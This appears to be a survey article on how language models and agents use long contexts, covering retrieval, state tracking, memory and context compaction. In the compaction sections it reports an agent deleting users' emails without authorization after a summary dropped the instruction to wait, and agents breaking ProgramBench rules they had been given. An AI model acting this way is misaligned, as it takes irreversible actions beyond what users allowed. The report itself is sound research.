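*Lost in the Middle* (Liu et al., 2023) showed that the position of information in the context affects how well a model uses it. Models were given 20 documents, one of which contained the answer to a question. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered about 76% of questions correctly when that document came first, 63% when it came last and 54% when it was in the middle, slightly less than the 56% it got without any documents. RULER (Hsieh et al., 2024) is a set of 13 tasks that range from finding planted sentences to following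 chains of variables and counting frequent words. All 17 models tested had advertised context windows of at least 32K tokens, but only about half performed satisfactorily at that length.

Newer models have largely mastered the easier part of using a long context, which is finding a fact stated in it. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on inputs of 8K to 512K tokens. On tasks that require finding a stated fact, models such as GPT 5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 were close to perfect at 512K, and the better open-weight models scored above 90% at 128K. Google Cloud's *Long context* advertises "near-perfect retrieval (>99%)" for Gemini, which is plausible for finding a single passage.

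Position still matters for some recent models, though, even on much shorter inputs. In *General Decision Models* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and Jev all used evidence least well when it was near the middle of texts of 4K to 16K tokens. Jev is restricted to a fixed set of possible answers. On LongBench, a set of questions about long documents, it scored 93.5% on inputs of 4K to 8K tokens but only 74.5% at around 20K. The longer inputs came with different questions, so some of that gap may be because those questions were harder.

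Combining facts from several places is harder than finding a single fact. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested models on sets of documents at 32K, 128K and 200K tokens. On questions that required information from several documents, the accuracy of Qwen3 Coder 480B fell from 93.07% at 32K to 60.70% at 200K, although the model still scored 81.71% at 200K on staying faithful to the documents. Across all models, accuracy on these questions fell faster than the other measures.

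Some questions in the same paper were about people and things that the documents never mention. At 200K tokens, GLM 4.6 invented an answer to nearly three quarters of these. Overall, Llama 3.1 405B was right 58.29% of the time at 128K, while Qwen3 4B, with about a hundredth of the parameters, was right 79.38% of the time at 32K. So an agent with a short, relevant context can do better than one with a much larger model and a full window.

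The length of context a model can use well also depends on how hard the question is, so a single figure for usable length applies only to a particular kind of question. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) used synthetic tasks of 128K tokens and others of up to 365K, and made the questions harder in several ways. GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 did well on several of the basic versions, but all models' scores fell sharply as the difficulty rose.

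In LEAPS, some tasks require the model to infer a pattern from many examples, such as how a particular chess player tends to move. A longer input contains more examples, so accuracy should rise with length. It sometimes did at first, but at greater lengths it usually fell. In one failure, GPT-OSS-120B had to predict market movements from rows of numbers. It noticed that the answer matched the last number in two examples, took this for the rule and ignored the rest of the input. (LEAPS also covers situations that change as the text goes on, the subject of the next section.)

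Developers' own figures can be much higher. Google's model card gives Gemini 4 Neon 95.2% on GraphWalks at 256K to one million tokens, according to NDTV Profit's *Google Rolls Out Gemini 4 Neon With One Million-Token Context Window*. GraphWalks fills the prompt with a long list of links between nodes and asks, for example, which nodes lie a given number of links away. The model has to combine facts from all over the list, so the high score is evidence that it can do this even with a million tokens in the prompt. But each link has the same simple form, and the question specifies which links to follow. The LEAPS results, though for other models, suggest that high scores on such tasks don't carry over to text where the model has to work out what is relevant.

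### Failing after finding the right text

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested whether models answer long prompts wrongly only because they miss the relevant passage. They took short problems that models usually solve, split each into the evidence needed to answer it and the question, and inserted up to 30,000 tokens of irrelevant essays between the two. The problems covered school mathematics (GSM8K), multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU), programming (HumanEval) and VarSum, a simple task the researchers created that asks for the sum of three of 50 listed variables.

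The researchers also asked the models to recite the evidence and the question word for word, and counted a single wrong token as a failure. With 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, yet its accuracy on them was 24.2 points lower than on the short versions. On VarSum, its accuracy fell by 59 points from 96% within about 7,000 tokens, while its recitation score fell by only 8 points. The models recited and solved the problems in separate requests, so the test shows that the model could find the evidence, but not that it did so every time it tried to solve a problem.

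Du and colleagues then replaced the essays with spaces. Accuracy usually improved but stayed well below accuracy on the short problems. In one example, x1 = 100, x2 = x1 and x3 = x2 + 46, and the task is to find x3. After 25,000 spaces, a model correctly worked out that x2 was 100, then wrote that it didn't have the value of x2 and could not answer.

In the strictest version, the researchers masked the filler so that the model could not attend to it at all. The model then had exactly the same evidence and question as in the short problem, only farther apart. These are the accuracies, in percent, without filler and with 30,000 masked tokens:

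| Task | Llama 3.1 8B, no filler | Llama 3.1 8B, masked filler | Mistral 7B, no filler | Mistral 7B, masked filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VarSum | 97.0 | 47.0 | 66.0 | 32.0 |
| GSM8K | 86.1 | 66.5 | 64.5 | 49.4 |
| MMLU | 62.8 | 41.7 | 53.8 | 42.0 |
| HumanEval | 57.3 | 7.3 | 34.8 | 26.9 |

Both of these models are small and date from 2024. Larger commercial models of the time held up better when the filler was spaces, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 made no mistakes on VarSum at any length. The strictest version of the test covers only the two small models because it requires masking tokens, which outside researchers can't do in a commercial model.

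Du and colleagues had the model recite the relevant text and then solve the problem in a new, short prompt that contained only the recitation. When the original prompt included about 26,000 tokens of essays, this raised Mistral's accuracy on the mathematics problems from 35.5% to 66.7%. The method works only when the model can tell what is relevant before it starts to solve the problem. An agent has the same difficulty judging relevance in advance when it has to shorten its own history.

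### Why accuracy falls with length

One proposed cause is that attention spreads over more tokens, since softmax gives each of them some weight. If one relevant token scores $\Delta$ higher than each of $n$ irrelevant tokens, its weight is

$$\frac{e^{\Delta}}{e^{\Delta} + n}.$$

If the relevant token's attention score leads the others by $\Delta = 10$, it gets 96% of the weight among 1,000 other tokens, 18% among 100,000 and 2% among a million. The lead has to grow by about 2.3 to keep the weight constant when the input becomes ten times as long. Models can evidently learn leads large enough to find one distinctive passage among 512K tokens. Combining many facts may be harder because the relevant passages also have to share the weight.

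Du and colleagues' results partly support this explanation. Essay filler usually lowered accuracy more than spaces did, as expected if irrelevant text draws attention away. When they put 30,000 spaces before the evidence, leaving it right next to the question, accuracy still fell by up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral. The distance between evidence and question had not changed, but the model had many more tokens to attend to. But dilution cannot explain the results with masked filler, because masked tokens receive no attention.

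Those results suggest that the cause is instead how the models represent position. Llama and Mistral use rotary position encoding, which rotates each query and key by angles proportional to the token's position, so position affects an attention score only through the distance between the two tokens. The masked filler therefore changed little except the distance between the evidence and the question. Du and colleagues attribute the effect to length alone, but their results are equally consistent with a combination of dilution and distance.

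A model handles long distances between tokens worse if they were rare in its training, and they are rare even when the training texts fill the whole window. A text of $n$ tokens contains $n - i$ pairs of tokens at distance $i$, so three quarters of all pairs are less than half the text's length apart, and only about 6% are more than three quarters of its length apart. Shorter documents make the imbalance worse.

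An and colleagues tested this explanation in *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?* (2024). Without further training, they changed the position encoding so that distant tokens used distances the model had often seen in training. The change raised the scores of Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2 72B by more than 10 points on long-input benchmarks, including RULER. Since the weights stayed the same, the models must already have had some ability to use distant text, which the original encoding suppressed.

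It is less clear whether a shortage of long training texts causes the remaining decline. *How to Train Long-Context Language Models (Effectively)* (Gao et al., 2025) describes ProLong, an 8-billion-parameter model that beat Llama 3.1 8B on most of the paper's long-input tasks with 5% as many tokens of long-context training. Books and code repositories were good sources of long text, but the model also needed high-quality short texts. The choice of texts therefore seems to matter at least as much as their quantity.

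Later training can also make a model worse at using long inputs. Yen and colleagues found that on LEAPS, Qwen3.5-35B and Nemotron-3-30B, both trained to reason at length before answering, scored up to one standard deviation below the base models they were trained from. Reasoning models often ran out of output tokens before they reached an answer, so some of these failures had little to do with reading the input. Raising the output limit from 8K to 16K tokens sometimes improved scores, but they levelled off after that.

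## Keeping track of a changing situation

A context window that holds every event so far may still not show the task state, because later events override earlier ones and the agent has to work out what still holds. Suppose a log records who may write to a database, and an office can replace a decision only if it ranks at least as high as the office that made it:

1. Access administration grants the backup service write access.
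2. The security office, which ranks higher, withdraws it.
3. The operations console, which ranks lowest, grants it again.

The backup service is not allowed to write, because the third event has no effect. An agent that relies on the latest line gets this wrong. The second line determines whether the service can write, but an agent can't tell from that line alone that it is still in force.

### What a model can work out in one pass

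Five people can occupy five rooms, one each, in only 120 ways, so a finite-state controller can follow a log of who swapped rooms with whom using seven bits of memory, looking up the new arrangement after each swap. This is harder for a transformer that has to answer as soon as it has read the log, because it processes all the tokens in parallel through a fixed number of layers.

A model could combine neighbouring swaps into pairs, then pairs into fours, and so on. That takes 10 rounds for 1,000 swaps and 20 for a million. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the number of swaps, while the model has a fixed number of layers.

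Probably no method always works with a fixed number of layers. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) explains that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in a class called $\mathsf{TC}^0$ if its numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the input length. These are the problems that fixed-depth circuits of "and", "or", "not" and "majority" gates can solve when the number of gates grows as a fixed power of the input length. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) uses the fact that tracking the order of five or more objects is complete for a class called $\mathsf{NC}^1$, which means that every other problem in that class can be converted into it. Most complexity theorists believe that $\mathsf{NC}^1$ is larger than $\mathsf{TC}^0$. If so, every transformer of this kind that answers in one pass fails at this tracking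 task once the log is long enough.

State-space models such as Mamba have the same limit, according to *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024). In its experiments on a closely related problem, transformers and Mamba needed more layers for longer sequences, whereas an ordinary recurrent network needed only one.

Some states are much easier to compute in parallel than others. Whether a lamp is on depends only on whether its switch has been pressed an odd number of times, and circuits with majority gates can count the presses. With the rooms, the order of the swaps matters too.

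### Writing down intermediate states

A model can get past this limit by writing down the arrangement after each swap. It then needs only the latest arrangement and the next swap to work out the next arrangement. According to *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), a model's depth limits how many sequential steps it can carry out without writing them down, while writing $T$ tokens allows about $T$ sequential steps.

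However, the model stays within $\mathsf{TC}^0$ if the number of tokens it writes grows only logarithmically with the input length. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, prove that a number of tokens proportional to the input length is enough to recognize every regular language. With that many tokens, the model can do anything a finite-state machine can do, including tracking the rooms.

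Lee (2026), in *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, a preprint from the company Attractor Dynamics, tested whether models could track the order of five items through a series of reorderings. After two events, Qwen3.8-27B gave the right order in 3 of 100 cases without visible reasoning and in 96 of 100 when it wrote intermediate steps. Without visible reasoning, it usually copied the latest event as its answer. The theorem does not explain these failures, since it concerns arbitrarily long inputs. With written steps, the model was right in every test of 8, 16 and 32 events, using about 240 tokens per event. At 256 events, it got the whole sequence of states right in one of four tests.

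Lee also gave ten models five documents with 1,000 room swaps each. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol solved all five by reasoning, and five of the other seven solved at most one. Sonnet's reasoning grew from about 3,100 tokens for 100 swaps to 27,700 for 1,000.

Lee then had models list the swaps, 50 lines at a time, and had a program apply them. All seven models tested this way at every length solved every document, and Sonnet's typical time for 1,000 swaps fell from 136 seconds to 10. The lines had a fixed format that a simple text-matching program could also read, so the test shows how much of the difficulty lay in combining the swaps.

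This division of labour still depends on accurate reading. In another of Lee's experiments, a small model with a trained add-on read windows of 43,687 events each. In one repeat of the test, it read 298 of 299 windows perfectly. In the remaining window, it misread event 278, which made the state wrong at all 43,410 positions from there to the end. Later swaps cannot repair this error, because each one rearranges an order that is already wrong.

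### Access logs that differ only in order

*Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (Guo and Guo, 2026) tested whether models can tell from a log whether a service may currently write to a resource. The logs follow the rank rule from the opening example and include permissions that expire, groups of services with shared permissions, and resources that accept changes only while a window is open. The prompt states the rules, and a program replays the events to find the correct answer.

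The logs come in matched pairs, one in which the service is allowed to write and one in which it is not. The two logs share their background events and wording, and differ only in the order or one field of the deciding events. For example, one log has a grant, a withdrawal and then a reconfirmation, while its partner has the reconfirmation before the withdrawal. A model that tracks which events occurred but not their order gives the same answer for both logs, so it gets only one right. Guo and Guo report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on cases to approve and the accuracy on cases to refuse, so chance is 0.5.

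When Qwen2.5-14B had to answer immediately, its accuracy fell from 0.83 after 8 events to 0.48 after 256. When it was given a list of the facts currently in force instead of the event log, its accuracy was between 0.93 and 0.95 up to 32 events and about 0.85 at 256. The model still had to combine permissions, groups and windows from the list to work out the answer. Adding the full log to the list lowered accuracy at 256 events from 0.85 to 0.67.

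Larger models and models trained to reason did better, but they also declined with length:

| Model | Events | Accuracy from the log | Accuracy from the task state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 256 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 256 | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1,024 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| QwQ-32B | 256 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 256 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1,024 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

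(In the first row, a program computed the state from the true events. In the others, it used events that Qwen2.5-14B had read from the log.)

At 256 events, gpt-oss-120b performed almost as well without the computed state as with it. At 1,024 events, it performed clearly better with the state and used about 1,300 tokens per decision instead of 28,000. In a second run at that length, the model scored 0.90 from the log, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. Guo and Guo conclude that the length at which a computed state becomes worthwhile depends on the model.

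The smaller models retained prohibitions better than reinstatements. In 64-event logs where a service had lost and regained its permission, Qwen2.5-14B wrongly refused 11 of 19 requests. It also refused more often as logs grew, but this doesn't explain the whole decline in performance. At 256 events, its scores for approving and refusing barely distinguished requests it should approve from those it should refuse.

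Guo and Guo varied the logs to find out what caused the decline. Raising the number of events about the service and resource in question from 3 to 17 had almost no effect on accuracy, but adding events about other services and resources lowered it, as did adding irrelevant lines. The models therefore seem to have failed to pick out the relevant events from the rest, much as they do in other long inputs.

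The theoretical limit on one pass doesn't explain these failures either. If no permission expires, the decision in force is the latest one from the highest-ranking office that has made any. A fixed number of parallel steps is enough to find that decision, but not to work out the arrangement of the rooms.

The study is a preprint and its logs are synthetic. It tested only open-weight models, so it doesn't show how the strongest commercial models would do. But the decline does not depend on one set of templates. When another model reworded the logs, Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.53 at 256 events. In a second set of tasks, about whether a shipment may leave a dock, gpt-oss-120b's score fell from 0.98 at 256 events to 0.72 at 1,024, compared with 1.00 from the computed state.

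### Memories that select lines without regard to order

An agent can avoid rereading a long log by keeping only some of its lines. Many memory systems choose lines by how well they match a question or how important they seem. A system that ignores the order of the lines can discard one the agent needs, and Guo and Guo prove how often this must lead to errors.

Suppose a log contains $m$ events of equal rank about one service's permission to write to one database. The log starts with a grant, followed by alternating withdrawals and reconfirmations, $(m-1)/2$ of each. One version ends with a withdrawal and then a reconfirmation, so the service may write. The other version swaps these last two events, so the service may not write. The wording of the events varies at random.

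The memory keeps $b$ lines. Since it ignores order, it is no more likely to keep the last withdrawal than any other withdrawal, and the same goes for the reconfirmations. The probability that it keeps at least one of the two deciding lines is therefore at most

$$\frac{b}{(m-1)/2} = \frac{2b}{m-1}.$$

If it keeps neither, the two versions leave the same lines in memory, and even a perfect reader must be wrong in one of them. The average error is therefore at least

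$$\frac12\left(1 - \frac{2b}{m-1}\right) = \frac12 - \frac{b}{m-1}$$

whenever this is positive. With $b = 2$ lines kept out of $m = 21$, there are ten withdrawals and ten reconfirmations. The memory keeps a deciding line at most 20% of the time, so the error is at least 0.4. Sorting the kept lines by time afterwards doesn't help, because the deciding lines are usually missing.

A memory that keeps the most recent lines about the service avoids this problem but can fail when offices differ in rank. If the security office makes a decision and the operations console then issues several orders that have no effect, those orders fill the memory and displace the decision. Keeping the last event that took effect for each fact works in both cases, but it requires the memory to apply the rules as events arrive.

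Guo and Guo tested these methods with a budget of two lines and a program that read the kept lines without mistakes. These are the error rates:

| Lines kept | 65 events of equal rank | Deciding event followed by 16 without effect |
|---|---|---|
| Best keyword matches | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Random lines about the service and resource | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Latest lines about the service and resource | 0.00 | 0.50 |
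| Last event that took effect, for each fact | 0.00 | 0.00 |

For the 65 events, the bound is 0.47, so the two methods that ignore order did about as badly as they had to.

With 24 service-resource combinations and three ranks, the full task state in these logs takes only about 110 bits if no permission expires, and at most 281 bits with the expiry dates used in logs of 256 events. This includes the rank behind each decision, which no question asks about but which the agent needs to tell whether the next event takes effect. The models needed far more space than this minimum because they read the state reliably only when each fact took up about 20 tokens of ordinary text.

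### Why models lose entries from their own ledgers

A language model could track the task state itself by keeping a ledger. Guo and Guo had Qwen2.5-14B rewrite a ledger of at most 256 tokens after every 16 events, and told it to drop facts that no longer held. After 256 events, its answers from the ledger were no more accurate than chance.

The final ledgers used only 171 tokens on average, so lack of space was not the main reason that just 8 of 80 mentioned the service and resource in question. The model had dropped entries that it judged inactive. It wrote each new ledger from only the previous one and the latest events, so a dropped entry could not return unless a new event mentioned it. The same thing happened in a simpler test where the whole state took about 83 tokens, and only 11 of 80 ledgers mentioned what the question was about.

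The same model could read single lines almost perfectly. Shown one line at a time, it extracted every field correctly from 35,743 of 35,744. Guo and Guo therefore had a program apply the rules to the extracted events and gave the resulting state to the model. The table shows accuracy after 256 events for Qwen2.5-14B and for phi-4, another model of about the same size:

| Method | Qwen2.5-14B | phi-4 |
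|---|---|---|
| Program applies the rules to the true events | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Model extracts events, program applies the rules | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Model reads the log and reasons for up to 4,096 tokens | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Model applies the rules to the extracted events | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Model keeps a ledger | 0.50 | 0.60 |

Most of the remaining errors in the second row came from the model's final answer. When the program decided the final answer too, accuracy was 0.98.

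In a further test, the program kept a table in which the model could overwrite entries but not delete them. This raised Qwen2.5-14B's score to about 0.70, while phi-4 reached only 0.53 to 0.61, depending on how many events it processed at once. Lost entries were only part of the problem, as the models also wrote wrong values into the table.

A person or a model has to write correct rules for the program. A 32-billion-parameter coding model did this for the shipments but not for the ranks in the access logs. Claude Opus 5.5, working only from the written policy and a description of the event format, wrote rules that gave wrong answers on 257 of 2,000 new logs. All the errors came from one ambiguity about what a reconfirmation does after a withdrawal. Once the researchers resolved it, the rules gave the right answer every time. Many real tasks have more gaps like this in their instructions.

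The harm from misreading a single line also depends on the rules. If all offices have equal rank, the next correctly read event about the same permission overrides a misread grant or withdrawal. But if ranks differ and the model mistakes a low-ranking office for the highest one, the program may block later events that should have taken effect.

Selecting the relevant events also worked. Guo and Guo tested a selector that keeps the whole log and, once given the question, picks out every line the answer depends on, usually about three. At 256 events, with the computed state limited to 512 tokens, Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.78 with the selector and 0.79 with the state, and phi-4 scored 0.89 and 0.81. Neither difference was statistically significant. The selector requires storing the entire log and knowing which kinds of event can affect an answer, whereas the program that computes the state can discard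 each event after applying it and doesn't need the question in advance.

The selector can also require less processing when there are few questions. Extracting the events from a 256-event log took about 117,000 tokens, because the model received its instructions again with every line, while reading the log once took about 7,000. The computed state required less total processing than rereading the log only after about 19 questions, or after two if the software reused its processing of the repeated instructions.

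### Agents that stop acting on what they know

In longer tasks, an agent may not be asked about the state at the right moment, so it has to notice for itself that an earlier fact bears on its next action. *Remember When It Matters* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta AI, describes agents that recognize a requirement and later violate it while fixing something else, or see a command fail and then try nearly the same one again. The information may still be in the context window, but it no longer affects what the agent does. The paper calls this "behavioral state decay".

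One remedy is a second model that monitors the agent and gives it reminders. At every step, this memory agent reads the task, the last eight messages and its own notes. It updates the notes, which cover progress, established facts, and what the agent has tried and with what result. Then it either adds a short reminder to the agent's next prompt or adds nothing. In one customer-service task, a user claimed to have Gold status with an airline, although the records showed an ordinary membership. The agent paid compensation based on this claim when it worked alone, but when the memory agent was present, it received a reminder to rely on the records.

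Wu and colleagues tested the method on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, and τ²-Bench, which simulates conversations with customers of an airline, a shop and a telephone company. Claude Opus 4.6 was the memory agent throughout.

| Benchmark | Agent | Tasks | Solved without reminders | Solved with reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85 | 37.6% | 45.9% |
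| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 85 | 43.5% | 45.9% |
| τ²-Bench | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 278 | 55.0% | 61.8% |
| τ²-Bench | Claude Opus 4.6 | 278 | 66.2% | 68.7% |

On Terminal-Bench, Sonnet solved seven more tasks and Opus solved two more. Opus's gain could easily be chance. Sonnet had help from a stronger model, so its gain may not come from better memory alone.

The paper's comparison of different versions of the method on τ²-Bench suggests this is possible. With Sonnet as the agent, the full method solved 61.2% of tasks in this comparison, and a version that gave advice without keeping notes solved 60.8%. Giving a reminder at every step did about as well as giving reminders selectively, at 61.5%, while showing the agent all the notes at every step solved 58.6%. The full method has a larger lead over advice without notes when the three kinds of customer service are weighted equally,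 at 64.3% against 61.0%. Much of that difference comes from the 50 airline tasks, where the full method solved 78% and advice without notes solved 62%.

The benefit also depends on how well the memory agent performs. When the untrained Qwen3.5-27B took that role for a larger Qwen model, the average score on a set of command-line tasks fell slightly, from 0.709 to 0.693. Training the memory agent raised the score to 0.734. Most of the remaining mistakes Wu and colleagues found were in deciding when to speak. The memory agent sometimes presented a guess as a fact, repeated information the larger model already had, or raised a needless concern that led to extra checks.

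## Shortening the history to fit

Reminders add to a context that may already be nearly full. On some current benchmarks, a single run produces several hundred thousand tokens (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026, *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*). When the context reaches its limit, the harness has to remove or rewrite part of it before the model can continue.

*Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) describes this as an update rule. Let $z_t$ be the context at step $t$, $n$ the limit in tokens and $C$ the method of shortening. The harness appends the latest action and observation to $z_t$, which gives $\bar z_{t+1}$, and then sets

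$$z_{t+1} = \begin{cases} \bar z_{t+1} & \text{if } |\bar z_{t+1}| \le n, \\ C(\bar z_{t+1}) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

From then on, the model sees only the shortened context, and the next shortening starts from it too. These are the main methods:

| Method | Trigger | What goes | What stays | What the agent can lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Too many tokens or messages | The oldest turns | The latest turns | Early instructions and decisions |
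| Masking | Too much old tool output | The text of old tool outputs | The agent's reasoning and actions, recent outputs | Details it never wrote down |
| Compaction | Context close to its limit | The whole conversation | A summary and the system prompt | Anything the summary omits |
| Folding | A finished subtask | The steps of the subtask | Its result | Side findings, reasons for the result |
| Eviction by label | Context over its budget | Completed work, in priority order | User messages, unfinished work | Details of the removed work |

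Many harnesses also save the full transcript, but summarizing it again at every call would be slow and expensive. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) estimates that turning an 800,000-token history into a 100,000-token summary with Claude Fable 5 would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes.

### Choosing before the question is known

An agent that shortens its history has to choose what to keep before it knows what it will need. *KVMem* (2026) notes that a limited memory, such as a summary, can be the same after two different histories, and a later question may depend on the difference. The agent can be sure of avoiding this problem only if it knows in advance what will matter. Belcak and colleagues give the example of an agent with a coin-tossing tool. If its summaries have a fixed maximum length, it must eventually lose some of the outcomes.

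Tirmazi and colleagues prove how long a summary must be by comparing compaction to a problem with two people. Alice knows the history and sends Bob one message. Bob then receives a question and has to answer it from the message alone. The shortest message that keeps Bob's error rate below a given level is exactly as long as the shortest summary that would do the same for an agent. Known lower bounds on the length of such messages therefore also apply to summaries, however capable the summarizer is.

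In one of their examples, an agent records which third-party packages a program uses. Later, a user asks whether any of them is on a list of packages with security flaws. That list could consist of any single package, so the agent's summary has to identify the exact set of packages the program uses. For $N$ packages out of $U$ possible ones, this takes at least $N \log_2(U/N)$ bits. With 200 packages out of $2^{20}$ (about a million), the minimum is about 2,470 bits, and listing the packages by number takes 4,000. If the agent had known the list of flawed packages beforehand, it could have stored the answer in one bit.

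Accepting a few errors doesn't help much. A Bloom filter is a compact record of a set that never misses a stored item but sometimes reports one that isn't there. A filter with a 1% false-alarm rate would need about 1,900 bits for the 200 packages. But checking it against a list of 1,000 flawed packages that the program doesn't use would almost certainly produce at least one false alarm.

A rewritten summary can be much shorter than a selection of the original items. Suppose there are 1,024 possible items, each taking 10 bits to name. A summary with one bit per item can record any subset in 1,024 bits, whereas a method that can only keep or drop items needs 10,240 bits in the worst case. But language models don't necessarily find such efficient summaries. Tirmazi and colleagues gave Anthropic's compaction service a set of 15,000 items and told it that later questions would only be about whether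 an item was in the set. The resulting answers were little better than random guesses, and far worse than those of a Bloom filter of the same size. A control experiment showed that the information had been lost during compaction.

### Dropping turns and hiding tool outputs

Truncation is predictable and takes little compute, but it discards old turns regardless of what they contain. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added an instruction to the first user message of histories of about 100,000 tokens. Keeping only the five latest turns almost never preserved it. In a separate set of coding sessions, the same method preserved 17.5% of the instructions, because the agent had sometimes repeated them while it worked.

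Masking targets tool outputs because they take up much of an agent's context and the agent can often obtain them again. In the version Salle and colleagues tested, the harness keeps about 40,000 tokens of recent tool output and replaces older outputs with a short placeholder. The tool's name and inputs stay visible, so the agent can see that it once read a file and can read it again. But it cannot recover an output that has since changed, such as the error message from a test that now fails differently.

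*The Complexity Trap* (2025) compared masking with summaries written by a language model. Salle and colleagues report that, in this comparison, masking solved as many software problems from SWE-bench Verified as summaries did and cost less. Both methods kept the original task description in the context, so the comparison doesn't show what happens when an agent loses its instructions. Salle and colleagues combined masking with summaries in their own, much longer runs and found little difference from summaries alone.

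### Compaction in coding agents

Tirmazi and colleagues examined version 0.125.0 of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, whose code is public. When the conversation passes a threshold below the size of the context window, Codex sends all of it to the model with a fixed request for a summary. The summary then replaces the conversation, a process called compaction. Codex then displays a warning that long conversations and repeated summarization may reduce accuracy. Google's Gemini CLI works similarly, but its prompt specifies a fixed structure for the summary. Anthropic's Claude Code first uses steps that need less computation, such as compressing large tool outputs, and OpenCode, an open-source agent, can mask old tool outputs. Salle and colleagues report that most harnesses compact when the window is 90% to 95% full.

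Summarizing a longer history loses more information, because summaries hardly grow with the text they replace. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) found this for four models with 8 to 120 billion parameters, and changing the prompt made little difference. Summarizing compresses the agent's most recent work as heavily as the rest, so the agent may have to rediscover what it has just learned. When Wang and colleagues lengthened histories from 10,000 to 100,000 tokens, the summaries also stayed about the same length and preserved fewer instructions.

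*Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) measured what very heavy compression removes. The researchers had Claude compress 2,000 facts about drugs from 111,000 characters to about 3,000, then asked it about 20 of them. It answered eight (40%) correctly and said it no longer had the other 12. The summary had room for only about 54 of the facts (under 3%) at their original length, so Claude may have known some of the answers from training, or the facts may have been regular enough to compress well.

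Salle and colleagues tested how compaction affects long tasks. Agents in OpenCode had to reimplement research papers (PaperBench), rebuild programs from their behaviour (ProgramBench) or improve small language models by further training (PostTrainBench). The researchers triggered compaction at different thresholds between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. At the lowest threshold, the GPT models compacted 15 to 28 times per run on average, while at the highest, agents compacted at most about twice.

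The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 barely changed with the threshold. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller window, scored 0.38 on PaperBench at 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 at 260,000 and above. No other method clearly beat an ordinary summary written by the agent's own model. When Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, wrote the summaries instead, GPT-5.4's PaperBench score fell from 0.59 to 0.43, but Opus 4.6 did about as well as before. The study ran each task only twice per setting, so it could easily have missed small effects.

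These agents could forget so much and still continue their work because it was saved in files. After its history was summarized, an agent could reread its own code to see how far it had got.

Compaction can also change how agents behave. In *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), a study of agents that work with data, compaction improved GPT-5.4's score on one benchmark by 6.4 points. But in a group of weaker agents that tended to stop too early, it raised the share of long, repetitive runs from 11% to 23%. Runs with compaction also made 1.7 to 3.1 times as many model calls.

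### Instructions that summaries leave out

An instruction about how to work may exist only in the conversation. The ProgramBench prompt gave agents three such rules: not to copy the original program, not to use the internet, and to write an original implementation. Salle and colleagues checked which rules each summary kept. The models had been explicitly asked to include constraints that should persist, but GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73 of the three rules on average, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51.

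Some agents did break the rules, but they started before the first compaction, so losing the rules cannot explain why they began. Salle and colleagues suggest that breaking a rule could instead cause an agent to leave it out of a summary, since the agent has little reason to repeat a rule it is already breaking.

The researchers also looked at 44 real coding sessions between people and Claude Code. Users had given 269 instructions before a compaction, and the next summary preserved 81% of them. The summaries omitted 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone.

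An agent can act against an instruction that the summary leaves out. Wang and colleagues asked an agent built on gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told to. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, the user sent a message such as "continue", which did not authorize any deletion, and the agent deleted emails in 30 of the sessions. It did so in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary omitted the instruction to wait (37%), and in 2 of the 25 where the summary kept it (8%). When the user repeated the instruction straight after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13.

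In the larger tests, summaries and other shortening methods preserved an average of only 17% of added instructions, compared with 81% in the Claude Code sessions. Part of the difference probably comes from how the tests were set up. Most of the summarizers were smaller open-weight models, and one set of histories joined about 128 unrelated conversations, which makes an instruction from the first one look irrelevant. But no method preserved more than 28.6% of the instructions that occurred naturally in coding tasks, so the artificial histories don't fully explain the difference.

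Wang and colleagues propose collecting such instructions separately and attaching them to every summary. This preserved more than 90% of the instructions in all three artificial scenarios. It works because a standing instruction is recognizable when the user gives it, even if nobody knows when it will matter. Most facts in a history are harder to judge in advance.

### Losing a fact over many rewrites

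Each new summary is usually based on the previous one, so a fact has to survive every rewrite. As an illustration, suppose that a fact survives each rewrite with probability 0.95, independently of the others. Its chance of surviving $k$ rewrites is $0.95^k$:

| Rewrites | Chance that the fact is still there |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 77% |
| 13 | 51% |
| 14 | 49% |
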